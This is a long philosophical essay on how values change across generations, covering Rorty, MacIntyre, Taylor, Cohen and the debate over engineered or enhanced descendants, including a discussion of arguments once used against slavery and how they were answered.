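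First Things' *Rorty, the disappointed realist* quotes Putnam's further complaint that if he regarded his friends' thoughts and experiences as merely objects of beliefs that help him cope, it would make no sense to talk of solidarity with them, because solidarity requires "commonsense realism about the objective existence of the people". Putnam also traced Rorty's doubts about representation to a frustrated wish for certainty. In a passage First Things also quotes, he agrees with Rorty that nobody can compare thoughts with reality as it is in itself, but thinks it is a mistake to give up the everyday idea that words represent things. Rorty never denied that other people exist, so the complaint about solidarity probably doesn't apply to him. It does highlight that solidarity is easiest to understand between people who all exist, and the Merged do not exist yet.

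John McDowell argued in *Rorty and His Critics* (2000) that Rorty had run together the standard of being accepted by one's peers and the standard of getting things right. Suppose a physicist says that nobody has achieved cold fusion in a laboratory. She wants her colleagues to accept this, but she also wants to be right, and that depends on whether cold fusion has occurred. McDowell does not think the second standard requires a view from outside all human practices, since ordinary physicists understand their own work this way.

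Rorty answered that a second standard would make no difference to what anyone does. If the physicist doubts whether her claim is true, she can only look for more evidence and more critics, as she would if she doubted whether it was justified. This seems right as advice to the physicist but wrong as an account of what she means by "true". A witness to an accident can know what she saw even if the whole village has agreed on another story and won't listen to her, and their agreement doesn't make that story correct.

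It is less clear how McDowell's point applies to Ruth. Whether the physicist's claim is true depends on what happened in the laboratory, but if value depends on attitudes, as Street argues, no similar event could show that Ruth is wrong about privacy. Still, Ruth doesn't have to be a realist to use the distinction. She thinks people who accepted slavery were wrong even when nearly everyone around them agreed with them, and she means more by this than that her own friends agree on a different view.

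The political theorist Norman Geras attacked the social half of Rorty's view in *Solidarity in the Conversation of Humankind* (1995). Rorty had supposed in 1989 that if someone had asked gentiles why they hid their Jewish neighbours from the Nazis, they would usually have given a local reason, for example that this Jew was a fellow Milanese, a member of the same trade union or another parent of small children. He thought "because she is a fellow human being" was too weak a reason to move anybody. Geras compared this with what rescuers had actually said, and found many who gave the reason Rorty thought unlikely, that they had helped because these were human beings in danger.

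Rescuers' memories, often recorded decades later, may make their motives look grander than they were. Still, Geras relied on testimony, whereas Rorty was guessing at the rescuers' motives. The testimony also fits Williams's example of the rescuers at the burning building. Rorty's general position is compatible with the testimony, because a community could teach its members to care about human beings as such, and he thought his own had begun to. But the testimony counts against his view that a sense of "us" has to be local to have any force.

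Geras also argued that people need truth to complain of injustice. If a regime's version of events were correct by the standards of its own community, its victims could say only that they had a different version. Rorty can reply that liberals will condemn the regime by liberal standards, and that the victims' testimony would convince any audience that was free to hear it. This reply covers most real cases, but not a regime that leaves no witnesses and no free audience. Geras thought it would still be true that such a regime had done what it did.

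### Designed members of "us"

Rorty hoped that liberals would keep enlarging their "us". In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* he defined a liberal, following the political theorist Judith Shklar, as someone who thinks that cruelty is the worst thing people do. He described moral progress as a growing ability to see differences of tribe, religion or race as unimportant beside shared pain and humiliation. He thought people learn this mostly from novels, films and journalism. He considered ethnocentrism harmless when the group wants to become larger and more varied and has learned to distrust ethnocentrism.

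Rorty was writing about people who already exist, whom liberals might or might not notice. Critical Posthumanism's *We have to start from where we are*, which takes its title from one of his phrases, starts from solidarity among all humans and lists genetic engineering among the threats that make such solidarity urgent. Engineered descendants complicate Rorty's account, because the people who decide whether to include them in "us" may also be deciding what they will be like.

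The Wider Circle are the easiest to include. They share most of Ruth's beliefs, they could argue with her, and they dislike cruelty even more than she does. Rorty says that pain ties human beings to animals, which have no language. This shows that he uses "us" for two groups that need not coincide, the people we can argue with and those whose suffering we mind. Cows could belong only to the second. The Wider Circle have extended that group a long way, and a liberal of Rorty's kind would find it hard to object, although very few liberals now live as the Wider Circle would want.

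The Merged share fewer of Ruth's beliefs, but by Rorty's standard they share enough for a conversation. They could discuss police states and loneliness with her, and they might understand her quite well, since their ancestors had private thoughts. They could also include her in their "us", perhaps as someone suffering from terrible isolation, though she might not welcome their sympathy. But an ever larger and more varied "us" has to contain people who differ from each other, and it is not obvious that the Merged still differ enough among themselves to value that variety.

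Creating the Merged also gets around Rorty's contrast between persuasion and conversion. The revolutionary wanted living sailors to leave their ship, and they refused because they could not see themselves doing it. A maker doesn't need to convince them. He can produce a New Being who has never held the old beliefs, so no one has to justify the change to an earlier self. Liberals who want an account that their earlier selves could accept would have to ask the makers for it before any New Being is made.

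The Contented Servants are the hardest case for Rorty. They are not in pain, and by their own account nobody humiliates them. Their makers could give them every belief that Ruth has about physics, history and music, so they would qualify as people she must justify herself to. If "objectivity" means agreement among as many people as possible, makers could also get more of it by making people who agree with them.

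Rorty's answer to Putnam rules this out. The Servants did not come to love service by a process that liberals would count as persuasion, so their agreement adds nothing to the case for servitude. But children do not acquire their first values by persuasion either, and Rorty insisted that socialisation goes all the way down. On his view, the Servants probably differ from ordinary children in what comes later. In a 1989 essay on education, he said that schools should first teach children what their society believes and that universities should then encourage students to doubt it. The makers of the Servants provided the first stage and designed them never to reach the second. A liberal can condemn the makers for that in the vocabulary of her own culture, which Rorty would say is the only one she has or needs.

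Rorty thinks nothing guarantees that the future will agree with us. Towards the end of "Solidarity or Objectivity?", he describes the comfort people get from believing in a fixed human nature. They think that even if the Persians had conquered Greece, something like Greek art and science would have appeared somewhere else sooner or later, and that even if tyrants ruled for a thousand years, our remote descendants would rediscover what the democracies had achieved. Rorty suspects that nobody can stop hoping that "something resembling us will inherit the earth", any more than people can stop hoping to survive death, but he doesn't want to turn the hope into a theory of human nature. In his 1989 book he wrote that power in Europe just happened to pass to people who pitied the humiliated, and that the world may just happen to end up under rulers who feel no such pity.

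Genetic design weakens this comfort further. People who trust human nature to bring back privacy or independence after a bad century assume that people in the next century will still have that nature, but the makers of the Merged or the Servants could change it.

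## Telling an improvement in values from a mere change

Suppose Ruth grades a change in values by how closely the result matches what she values today. She can never grade a future change as an improvement, because any departure from her values counts as a loss. The past will look to her like a long improvement leading up to her own lifetime, and the future like a decline. A Roman senator who used this rule would have placed the high point in his own lifetime instead. Ruth also has reason to reject the rule because, when she changed her mind about solitude, she departed from something she then valued, and she thinks she was right to.

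Defenders of the standpoint reply can avoid the rule without looking for a standard outside everyone's values. Besides judging particular things good or bad, Ruth values not contradicting herself, getting the facts right, and not believing something only because it suits her. She can use these concerns to approve of a change that overturns one of her present verdicts. It is less obvious how far from her present verdicts they could justify moving, or how she could tell a change they support from one that merely happened to her.

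### Alasdair MacIntyre on crises

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) began with people whose beliefs have collapsed. One example in his 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, reprinted in 2006, is a man who believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly until they suddenly fire him. He has to reconsider years of friendly remarks, because what he took as evidence of their esteem fits other explanations equally well. MacIntyre calls this an *epistemological crisis*.

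MacIntyre thinks that to end the crisis, the man needs a new story that explains both how he could sensibly have believed what he did and how he could have been so badly misled. Swapping one belief for another isn't enough. If he decides that everybody lies all the time, he can explain why he was misled, but not why he has been right about so many other people. If he learns that the firm was hiding its debts and had told his colleagues to keep cheerful, he can explain both.

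MacIntyre's best-known example is Hamlet, who comes home to the Danish court and can't tell how to interpret what has happened there. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) says the essay compares a person in this position to a community of inquirers whose theories are in trouble. A tradition, such as Aristotelian physics or a school of moral thought, enters a crisis when it keeps meeting problems that it can't solve but should be able to by its own standards. If a rival solves those problems and also explains why the older tradition was bound to run into them, people in the older tradition have a reason to adopt the rival based on standards they already accept.

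MacIntyre was answering readers of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who had concluded that successive scientific outlooks are too different to compare rationally. According to *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz 2019), MacIntyre kept to this view of traditions in all his later work. On his view, people can say only that the winning tradition is the best account anyone has given so far, not that it is true, and their idea of what makes an account good may change too. This is enough for Ruth, who wants to compare two outlooks, not to certify either as final. But a tradition with very low standards for itself may never have a crisis, however bad it is.

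### Charles Taylor on showing that a change was a gain

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor developed MacIntyre's idea into a general account of moral argument. Taylor (1989), in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, blames much scepticism about ethics on a demand for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are also enough to settle the dispute. In deep disagreements nothing seems to meet both conditions. Taylor replies that people can often compare two outlooks by examining the passage from one to the other. He describes three ways of showing that the passage was a gain:

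1. **The new outlook explains difficulties that holders of the old one already recognise.** Aristotelians believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. They looked in vain for something that went on pushing it. On theories of inertia, continued motion needs no explanation, and a physicist who accepts one can also see why the Aristotelians' search failed.
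2. **The new outlook succeeds at something that holders of the old one can't dismiss or explain.** Earlier natural philosophers wanted mainly to understand the order of the cosmos and find their place in it. They expected practical know-how to remain a minor matter. When modern science gave people enormous power to predict and control events, they could not account for it. Nor could they call it irrelevant, because everyone already links understanding a thing with being able to deal with it.
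3. **The change itself consists in removing an error.** Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody resents a person they love. Once he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he is sure that he loves her. He trusts his new opinion because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

In each case, someone can tell a convincing story of how a person would gain by moving from the old view to the new, but not an equally convincing story of how they would gain by moving back.

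Taylor thinks some moral changes resemble the change in physics. In the middle of the eighteenth century, crowds still watched executioners torture criminals to death. The spectators thought pain mattered, but they also thought that a terrible crime had disturbed an order that included both human society and the cosmos, and that a terrible punishment helped to restore it. People who have good reason to stop believing in that order lose the belief that outweighed their dislike of suffering. They can condemn the torture without a new principle, because an old one has become more important. Taylor allows that this change also had other causes, some of them possibly sinister.

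The claim that a change removed a confusion is easy to abuse. Taylor describes Pete, who screams at his parents and feels cheated. His parents tell a social worker that Pete thinks the eldest child is owed more. Later Pete behaves better, describes his old feelings in his parents' words, and is confident that he has grown up. But a boy whose parents had worn him down might say the same. If Pete did learn something, it is because he could never have defended the principle that the eldest is owed more once he stated it openly. Anyone can check that without relying on how satisfied he is now.

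A relativist can object that Taylor has only shown how people who already agree about a lot can persuade each other. Taylor largely accepts this. His arguments always depend on what a particular opponent already accepts or could not reject while thinking clearly. He admits that some cultures may be too far apart for such arguments to work, and that we have almost no understanding of the place of human sacrifice in Aztec life. He only denies that people can know argument is hopeless before trying it.

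### Could a defender of slavery have seen the change as an improvement?

Taylor notices that people who justify atrocities seldom reject the moral rule they are breaking. Nazi propagandists claimed that their victims were not really human, were dangerous, or had committed terrible crimes, rather than saying that murder was fine. Taylor finds a similar pattern among opponents of equality for women, who granted that women were human beings but said that, unfortunately, something stood in the way of equality.

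Many American defenders of slavery argued like this too. A Virginian slaveholder in 1850 might believe that human beings have a right to liberty, that a Christian must care for his neighbour, and that families are sacred. He might reconcile these beliefs with owning people by claiming that black people lack the intelligence to govern themselves and that his slaves are content.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, attacked the first plea with the slaveholders' own laws. In a speech in 1852 he said that Virginia punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them and only two if a white man did. Southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Nobody passes laws like these about cattle, so the legislators plainly believed that slaves were responsible, intelligent people. Douglass relied only on premises that the Virginian could not easily give up,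 and his speech was itself evidence against the plea.

Defenders of slavery who claimed that slaves were content had to explain why they kept running away. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, proposed that runaways suffered from a disease, which he named drapetomania, much as the Aristotelians looked for something that kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Anyone who thinks that slaves want what other people want can explain why they ran, and also why a doctor who needed them to be content would invent an illness. Changing views in the other direction brings no such gain, because an abolitionist has no puzzle about runaways that believing in drapetomania would solve.

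So this slaveholder could have been shown, from beliefs he already held, that giving up slavery was an improvement. John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became a clergyman, made much the same change. He was already a devout Christian when he commanded slave ships in the early 1750s, and he left the sea because of illness, not conscience. In a 1788 pamphlet he condemned the trade, writing that he'd had no scruples at the time and that inattention and self-interest had kept the nation from seeing the evil. Without changing his religion, Newton could tell the kind of story MacIntyre asks for, one that explains both why the trade had seemed acceptable and how he had been misled.

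Other defenders of slavery would have been harder to persuade. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh denied that people were born equal and thought that slavery would suit many white workers too. Douglass's argument doesn't work against him, because he doesn't accept the right to liberty that it relies on. A critic could still challenge his claim that masters cared for their slaves by pointing to masters who whipped slaves and sold their children. But that argument might only lead him to want kinder masters.

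The abolitionists' story about slavery is better than the slaveholders' because it explains facts that troubled the slaveholders themselves, not because the winners of a conflict can tell a flattering story about the losers' mistakes. If the South had won the Civil War, its historians would have explained abolitionism as Northern sentimentality, but they would still have had to explain the runaways and the testimony of former slaves like Douglass.

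### Why self-criticism may need other people

Newton also remarked that no friend had ever suggested to him that the slave trade was wrong. The philosophers Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji would think this mattered a great deal. In *The View from Within* (2011), they ask how a person can rationally change the standards by which she judges everything else. If she judges those standards by themselves, she will approve of them. She can remove contradictions and clarify her commitments, but they think this mostly tidies up what she already believes.

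Their solution is criticism from a trusted person who is committed to different standards. Fisch describes how it works in Tablet's *Ambivalence as a Jewish Value*. A critic can't refute a norm by using only that norm, so she has to argue as if her listener already shared some of her own values. The listener sees himself portrayed as a slightly different person from the one he took himself to be, and this may make him ambivalent about the norm. While he is ambivalent, he no longer fully supports the norm and can weigh it against his other commitments. Fisch borrows the idea of ambivalence from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who regarded it as a disease of the mind. Fisch calls it a blessing, and he thinks that just studying other people's views seldom produces it.

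Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, agrees that outsiders help but denies that they are necessary. Albert Einstein began his general theory of relativity by imagining what a man in free fall would feel. The puzzle behind the theory, why two kinds of mass always have matching values, had been part of Newtonian physics from the start. Mathematicians likewise discovered new geometries because one of Euclid's own postulates had always looked doubtful. Ben-Menahem also denies that a person's beliefs form a logical system built on axioms. People often believe that a commitment is fundamental and then find that it isn't, as Ruth did with her first principle about privacy.

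Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that most people's views, including his own, do not hold up when someone questions them on their own terms. He thinks people keep these views largely because they refuse to examine them. So the slaveholder may have needed Douglass less to supply new standards than to stop him from changing the subject.

Millgram's more serious objection is that Fisch and Benbaji show only that trusted criticism is *effective*, not that it is *legitimate*. If a person accepts premises that her own outlook tells her to reject, because she has lost track of which opinions are hers and which are her friend's, she may be making a mistake. Couples often take on each other's tastes and opinions, and the old ones come back after they separate. Millgram sees something similar in German politics, where parties descended from Nazism and Communism again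 win seats. He suggests that some Germans had only been adapting to surroundings that would not tolerate their views. He expects a change to last when the person has understood it to be legitimate.

This gives Ruth a rough way to interpret a long stay among the Merged. If she comes home admiring them and the admiration fades within a year, she was probably just fitting in. If it lasts when she no longer has a reason to please them, she may have learned something. But an injury can also cause lasting change, and the return of an old opinion doesn't make it right, as the German example shows.

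Millgram also suggests a different use for reflective equilibrium. He imagines a scientist who builds a population of robot researchers, each of which removes contradictions from its own small stock of beliefs. Contradictions give the robots something to investigate, so a robot that reaches equilibrium stops discovering anything. The scientist restarts it by copying in some of its neighbours' beliefs, marked as only half accepted. Millgram proposes that a person whose views all fit together might likewise take this as a sign to try on someone else's. He thinks a view in which everything fits is often a sign of a crank, except in special areas such as grammar. Nobody has yet run the experiments he thinks would be needed to justify this proposal, which reverses the usual assumption that views are in good order when they all fit together.

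### The argument from past moral error

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it, because nearly every past society did. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained. Williams notes that his parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are the right ones, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it would be naive to assume that one generation is so special.

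He also argues from the number of ways a society can go wrong. It might be mistaken about animals, prisons, abortion, distant poverty or future generations, among other things. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that her society is not catastrophically wrong on each of fifteen independent questions. The chance that it has avoided catastrophic error on all fifteen is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent, so she should think that at least one such error is more likely than not. This figure is correct only if the questions are independent. If a society that judges one of them well tends to judge the others well too, the chance of at least one error is lower, though never below 5 per cent.

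Evan Williams writes for people who believe in objective moral facts, and his inductive argument can seem to depend on such facts. Without them, the history of moral change might show only that later people will disagree with us, as we disagree with the Romans. A reader raised a similar objection to *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a post on the forum LessWrong that borrows the title of Williams's paper, arguing that such catastrophes become visible only from an external reference point and that no reference point is the true one.

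The slavery case suggests a version of the argument that someone who accepts the standpoint reply can make, since it needs no reference point outside her own values. Many slaveholders were wrong by standards they already held but had not applied honestly. If that has been common, and people today have no particular reason to think they apply their own standards better, then they too are probably doing something their own standards condemn.

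She can also use those values to look for the mistake. Williams points out that Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, the slaughter is as bad as killing a million people a year. Both assumptions are disputable, but people can accept them without adopting an alien outlook.

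Williams concludes that finding our moral mistakes is an urgent task, and that societies should save resources and stay flexible so that they can change course quickly. People who engineer their descendants therefore have a reason not to make present values permanent, since that would make the errors permanent too. But the argument doesn't favour any particular replacement. Even if some of Ruth's values are probably wrong, it doesn't follow that privacy is one of them, or that the Merged have found the right alternative.

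### Reasons and installation in the three futures

MacIntyre's and Taylor's accounts suggest a test, though neither states it in this form. A change in values is *reachable by reasons* if someone who holds the old values could make it in steps, each of which corrects an error or answers a difficulty that she can recognise. Rorty similarly wanted liberals to be able to justify their changes of mind to their earlier selves. A change is merely *installed* if its cause would have worked just as well without such reasons.

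Engineered descendants have all their first values installed, so we can't tell whether a value is an improvement from how they came to hold it. A child who learns at school that the earth goes round the sun has not repeated Galileo's reasoning, but the reasoning is available. Likewise, Ruth should ask whether reasons lead from her present values to those of her descendants, even if no one ever follows them.

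Reasons take her a long way towards the Wider Circle. She already thinks it wrong to hurt a dog for amusement. When she asks why farmers may treat pigs as they do, she finds pleas of the kind Taylor describes, such as that pigs don't feel much or that people can't be healthy without meat. She can investigate these pleas, and if they fail she has reason to change without adopting any new principle. She may still stop short of full concern for animals, because the plea that human beings matter more to human beings, which Bernard Williams defended, is not a factual mistake that investigation could expose.

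Ruth now accepts the openness of the Merged and objects only that they can't keep a memory back. Their defender might argue that this inability makes their trust possible, just as a treaty is worth more when each side can inspect the other's weapons. Ruth can recognise this as a reason, but she may answer that she would rather be trusted by people she could have lied to. Neither of them has tricked the other, and it is unclear whether further argument would persuade Ruth to drop her remaining objection.

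The Contented Servants seem to pass the test more easily than they should. The slaveholder's pleas, that his slaves were content and that they were unable to govern themselves, failed because they were false. The makers of the Servants can say that they have made both pleas true. People who oppose slavery only because it rests on false pleas then have no reason left to object, and perhaps they ought to accept the Servants as a harmless version of slavery.

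Ruth can repeat her earlier reply that the Servants' contentment is no evidence that service is good for them, because the makers arranged it. This blocks the makers' argument but doesn't rule out others, although nobody has suggested one that doesn't begin with what the rulers want.

Ruth might also consider the reverse change, in which a Servant regains the ability to reflect and comes to reject her service. That Servant could explain why service had seemed good to her and who had wanted it to seem so. But the Servants could explain Ruth's view too, by saying that she objects only because her ancestors evolved to resent subordination, since subordinates had fewer children. A causal explanation alone therefore can't show that either change is a gain. Taylor's arguments also need a difficulty that the other side recognises, and the makers have made sure that the Servants have none. By Millgram's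 rule, their perfect contentment would be a signal to listen to someone else.

### Tampered reasons and improvements without argument

Someone can also install values in a person through a chain of reasons. Suppose a man wants Ruth to accept the Contented Servants and has years to work on her. He chooses which books reach her, pays kind and clever people to befriend her, and arranges the hard cases in the order that suits him. Every step would look to her like a reason, and some would be good ones. Fisch and Benbaji's method is especially easy to exploit because it works through trust, which people can earn dishonestly.

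Ruth can partly protect herself by going through the steps again in a different order, listening to the best opponent of each, and asking whether the person who chose her arguments would have chosen the same ones if the conclusion had been false. Learning that somebody selected the arguments is a reason to check them, but not to reject the conclusion, because good teachers select arguments too. A designer who makes minds can go further than any bad teacher, because he can decide which considerations will strike them as reasons and whether they will ever want to check.

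But some good changes happen without argument. Taylor thinks that people who come to see their own society as one of many possible ones have a truer grasp of human life, and that it may be nearly impossible to argue anybody into this view. Ben-Menahem mentions a teenager who loses her faith after catching her mother secretly eating on a holy fast day. This might start her thinking and lead her to a decision she can defend, though what she saw was not an argument against religion. Ending slavery in the United States took a war, and many former slaveholders never changed their minds. Emancipation was still an improvement, and the slaveholders' own principles had given them reasons to accept it.

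Some personal changes are too abrupt for anyone to supply the steps. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work Ben-Menahem discusses, described decisions that transform the person making them, so that she can't know in advance what her later self will care about. It is unclear whether to judge such a decision by the values she had before it or the ones she has afterwards. Her later satisfaction doesn't settle this, for the same reason that the Servants' contentment doesn't. She can still look afterwards for reasons that her earlier self would have recognised. Finding them is evidence that she improved. If she finds none, she may have changed for the worse, or she may not have looked hard enough. Many Romans would have found nothing in their own values against slavery, though those values contained some of the grounds for opposing it. So if Ruth can't find a route to some value of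 the Merged, that is weaker evidence against the value than finding a route would be for it.

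## Does judging by our own values license parochialism?

Ruth still objects that none of the Merged can keep a memory private, and she has found no reasons that would settle the matter for both sides. She will go on judging them by her own values, because she has no others. She might then come to think that the future ought to belong to people like her, and that she is entitled to make sure it does. That would be parochialism, which is giving weight to one's own kind or outlook merely because it is one's own, or refusing to let other people's outlooks count against it.

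It is easy to slide like this because four different claims sound alike:

1. We judge futures by values we hold.
2. Those values favour our own kind.
3. Those values need no revision.
4. We may impose those values on others.

The standpoint reply supports only the claim that we judge by values we hold. Ruth used her own values when she changed her mind about solitude, so she can judge by them without thinking them beyond revision. The record of past moral error gives her reason to expect more changes. Favouring one's own kind doesn't make one's values final either, since a mother who favours her son may still discover she has been wrong about what is good for him.

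Even someone with sound values may have no right to impose them. She may be right that her neighbour drinks too much, but she still can't pour his whisky down the sink. People also impose their values for the sake of outsiders. Many inquisitors, for example, believed they were saving the heretic's soul.

### Standards that are ours but not about us

A standard that belongs to human beings need not favour them, though critics of the standpoint reply often assume that it must. People can value things other than themselves. Ruth hates to see someone beat a dog. Her hatred comes from evolution and her upbringing, but what she cares about is the dog. Someone who thinks that suffering is bad whoever suffers it also holds a standard that doesn't mention her or her species.

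Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, argues that even if our standards of good and bad are part of our nature, it doesn't follow that, by those standards, we should leave our nature as it is. He suggests that evolution may have produced a species whose nature is to try to change itself. Natural selection does little to remove genes that harm people after they have had their children, so people's bodies and minds decline with age. Anyone who resents this is using human values to find fault with the human condition. Blackford quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who infers from judgments like these that our standard of goodness is "somewhat independent of our concept of human nature".

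Blackford also discusses an exchange about death between the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny. Scheffler thinks we should embrace the fact that we die. Kolodny considers a more modest version of Scheffler's view, that a life without end would not be a human life, and asks why we shouldn't prefer an endless life to a human one. Whether a life is human is a different question from whether it is good by human standards, so Scheffler needs a further argument to get from one to the other.

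Blackford still thinks we have to choose by values we already hold, though he denies that these commit us to staying human. He criticises the writer Ted Chu, who wants humanity to create "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward, and who thinks human happiness is worth pursuing only as a means to such larger ends. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt Chu's goal unless it serves, perhaps indirectly, something she already cares about.

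So a person who favours human beings needs some defence other than the fact that she is human and doing the judging. But this does not show that favouring them is wrong. As Bernard Williams pointed out, many of our values are about us.

### Agar on goods that belong to a species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose books Blackford discusses, welcomes moderate enhancement, which would raise people's abilities to around the best that humans now achieve. He rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's running or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. As a *species relativist*, Agar thinks that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He therefore wants people to assess enhancements by human standards and not just by how much they increase some capacity.

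If the Merged are a different species, solitude could be good for Ruth but worthless to them. She would have a reason not to become one of them, but no reason to say that their lives are worse for lacking solitude. Agar's argument is better suited to people considering transforming themselves than to people judging strangers.

If the Merged are still human, human standards apply to them, and we need to know what those standards are. Blackford accepts that people everywhere have valued the survival of their societies, loved their children and felt some sympathy for outsiders. Beyond a minimum like this he finds wide variety, and he thinks some clashes of values within modern societies are permanent. A longer list of universal human values, if there is one, might include a dislike of human limits, which would favour enhancement. Blackford thinks Agar would have a stronger argument if he simply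 appealed to values he shares with his readers.

Agar also needs to say where a species ends. He follows biologists who define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create a barrier to breeding. Blackford replies that the barrier would be mostly psychological. People who didn't age might marry one another, much as rich people in Hollywood do, without leaving the species. In any case, it would be strange if the value of privacy to the Merged depended on whether they could have children with people like Ruth.

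Agar's stronger worry is about choices that change the chooser. Someone who wrongly chose radical enhancement might be glad of it afterwards, like the girl in Harman's example. Blackford answers that our present values usually include some openness to changing them. Children want to grow up, and people train as doctors or become parents knowing that their priorities will shift. Societies' values also shift. Blackford says that if our ancestors had foreseen how attitudes to sex would change, they might have prevented changes that now seem good to us.

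But would-be parents can watch other parents, whereas the first people to join the Merged could not talk to anyone who had already done so. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's contrast between aspiring to a role one partly understands and setting out on an adventure. Radical enhancement would be an adventure for a whole society. He therefore favours small steps, with chances to reconsider. He also worries that enhanced and unenhanced people might lose the spontaneous sympathy that people now feel for one another, and that conflict might follow. These are good reasons for caution, but someone with no special attachment to human beings could accept them too.

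### Judging from within a form of life

*Moral Enhancement and the Human Condition* (2018) argues that trying to enhance people morally by radically changing the human condition is self-defeating. It argues that all our judgments of human excellence and deficiency rest on the human "form of life", so radically transforming that form of life would destroy the conditions that allow us to call the result an enhancement.

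Courage may show why this is attractive. We admire courage partly because human beings can be hurt or killed and are afraid of it. People who could not be hurt would have little use for the word, and it would be odd to say their designers had perfected courage.

However, Ruth is judging now, while the human form of life still exists, so she can make her judgments even if the Merged may one day lack what they would need to make them. If radical change would leave us no basis for calling the Merged better than we are, it would also leave us none for calling them worse, so an opponent of enhancement could not condemn them either. The opponent might reply that losing our ideas of excellence would itself be a terrible loss. But that reply compares a world that has the human form of life with one that lacks it, which the argument seemed to rule out.

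### Cohen's conservatism

G. A. Cohen, who had worried about the influence of his Oxford education, was a philosopher of the left, but in an essay published after his death he defended what he called a conservative bias. He argued that we should tend to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain this with an imaginary case. Suppose Michelangelo carved his David from a unique material, then realised he could make an even more beautiful Eve, but only by destroying David and reusing the material. On Cohen's view, we should keep David. Someone who would give it up cares about the beauty the statue happens to carry but not about the statue itself, and so overlooks what Cohen calls its *particular value*. Cohen also recognises *personal value*,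 which a thing has because of its relation to the person who values it. For example, a bride may keep her wedding dress even when she could have a finer one.

Cohen thought human beings have value of both kinds. We have a reason to preserve them because they are valuable creatures, and a further reason because "they are us". Even if genetic techniques could remove bad traits such as envy, he would not want to remove all of them, because some belong to the package that we cherish.

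Whether this counts against the Merged depends on what happens to everybody else. If Michelangelo had a second block, he could carve Eve and leave David alone. Similarly, people could create the Merged alongside people with private memories, without replacing anything that now exists. Cohen's bias gives Ruth a reason to object if the Merged would replace people like her.

Even then, the comparison with a statue is poor, because all the private people now living will die anyway. One of Cohen's other examples is closer. A college teaches only undergraduates, and some new professors want to admit doctoral students because this would improve the undergraduates' education. They may be right about the teaching, but an older colleague opposes them because he thinks the college has an identity worth keeping. A college outlasts its members, and Ruth likewise wants a way of life to outlast everyone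 who now lives it.

Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can justify replacing something valuable, though we should still regret what we lose. So Ruth could accept his view, decide that the Merged would be so much better off that she should make way for them, and still mourn solitude. His bias also favours whatever valuable things exist at the time. Once the Merged have lived for a few centuries, it favours them, and one of them could cite Cohen against anybody who wanted to give them back their privacy. His view therefore gives people a reason to protect what they have, but it doesn't show that human beings in their present form have a permanent claim to protection.

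Pugh and colleagues also doubt that a valuable thing's mere existence explains much of our reluctance to replace it. In another version of their story, Michelangelo has enough material for both David and Eve. As soon as he finishes Eve, he wants to destroy it to make something still better. Most people will mind this much less than losing David, although Eve exists and is beautiful too. They think this is because people have long admired David, while Eve has no such history. They also point out that many enhancements improve something without replacing it. Ageing destroys abilities that people treasure, so a conservative of Cohen's kind has a reason to welcome a treatment that slows it.

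### Partiality for humanity

"They are us" could be a respectable reason for favoring someone, as when a woman saves her own mother before two strangers, or a disreputable one, as when someone saves a man because he is of her own race. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for an account that makes partiality for humanity respectable. They think Williams failed to provide one, because a racist could also treat his preference as needing no support, even if most racists have not. On their view, partiality is reasonable only when some valuable attachment supports it.

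To find one, they turn to the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who had defended partiality towards one's fellow citizens. Hurka thinks the case for partiality depends on how far people share a history and how much good that history has produced. Two former SS men share a history, but it is an evil one and gives neither a reason to favour the other. A perfect clone of a man's wife would have all her good qualities but no history with him. Most citizens of a country never meet, but together they may have built something like a national health service, and Hurka thinks this can justify partiality between them, though a weaker kind than between close friends.

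Pugh and his co-authors extend this to the species in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. Only human beings share the part of history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons, and that history has produced science, art and a lot of happiness. They add that each of us may live better for belonging to a common human enterprise, even though we know hardly any of the others who take part.

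They test how strong this reason is by varying Williams's burning building. If a permanently unconscious human being is in one room and a kindly extraterrestrial with all the abilities of a person is in the other, they think we must save the extraterrestrial. If the human being is also a person, they think we may choose the human. So being human seems to matter as a tie-breaker, after we have given everyone the respect that persons deserve. But they also think we might be permitted, up to a point, to save humanity before an alien civilisation that was objectively more valuable. These verdicts are hard to reconcile, since a tie-breaker can't outweigh a difference in value.

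A weak reason may be enough when people are deciding whom to create. Nobody is harmed by never existing, so the interests of possible posthumans don't compete with ours the way the extraterrestrial's do. Pugh and his co-authors accept that we could refuse to replace human beings with superior beings, even if doing so would be better from an impartial point of view.

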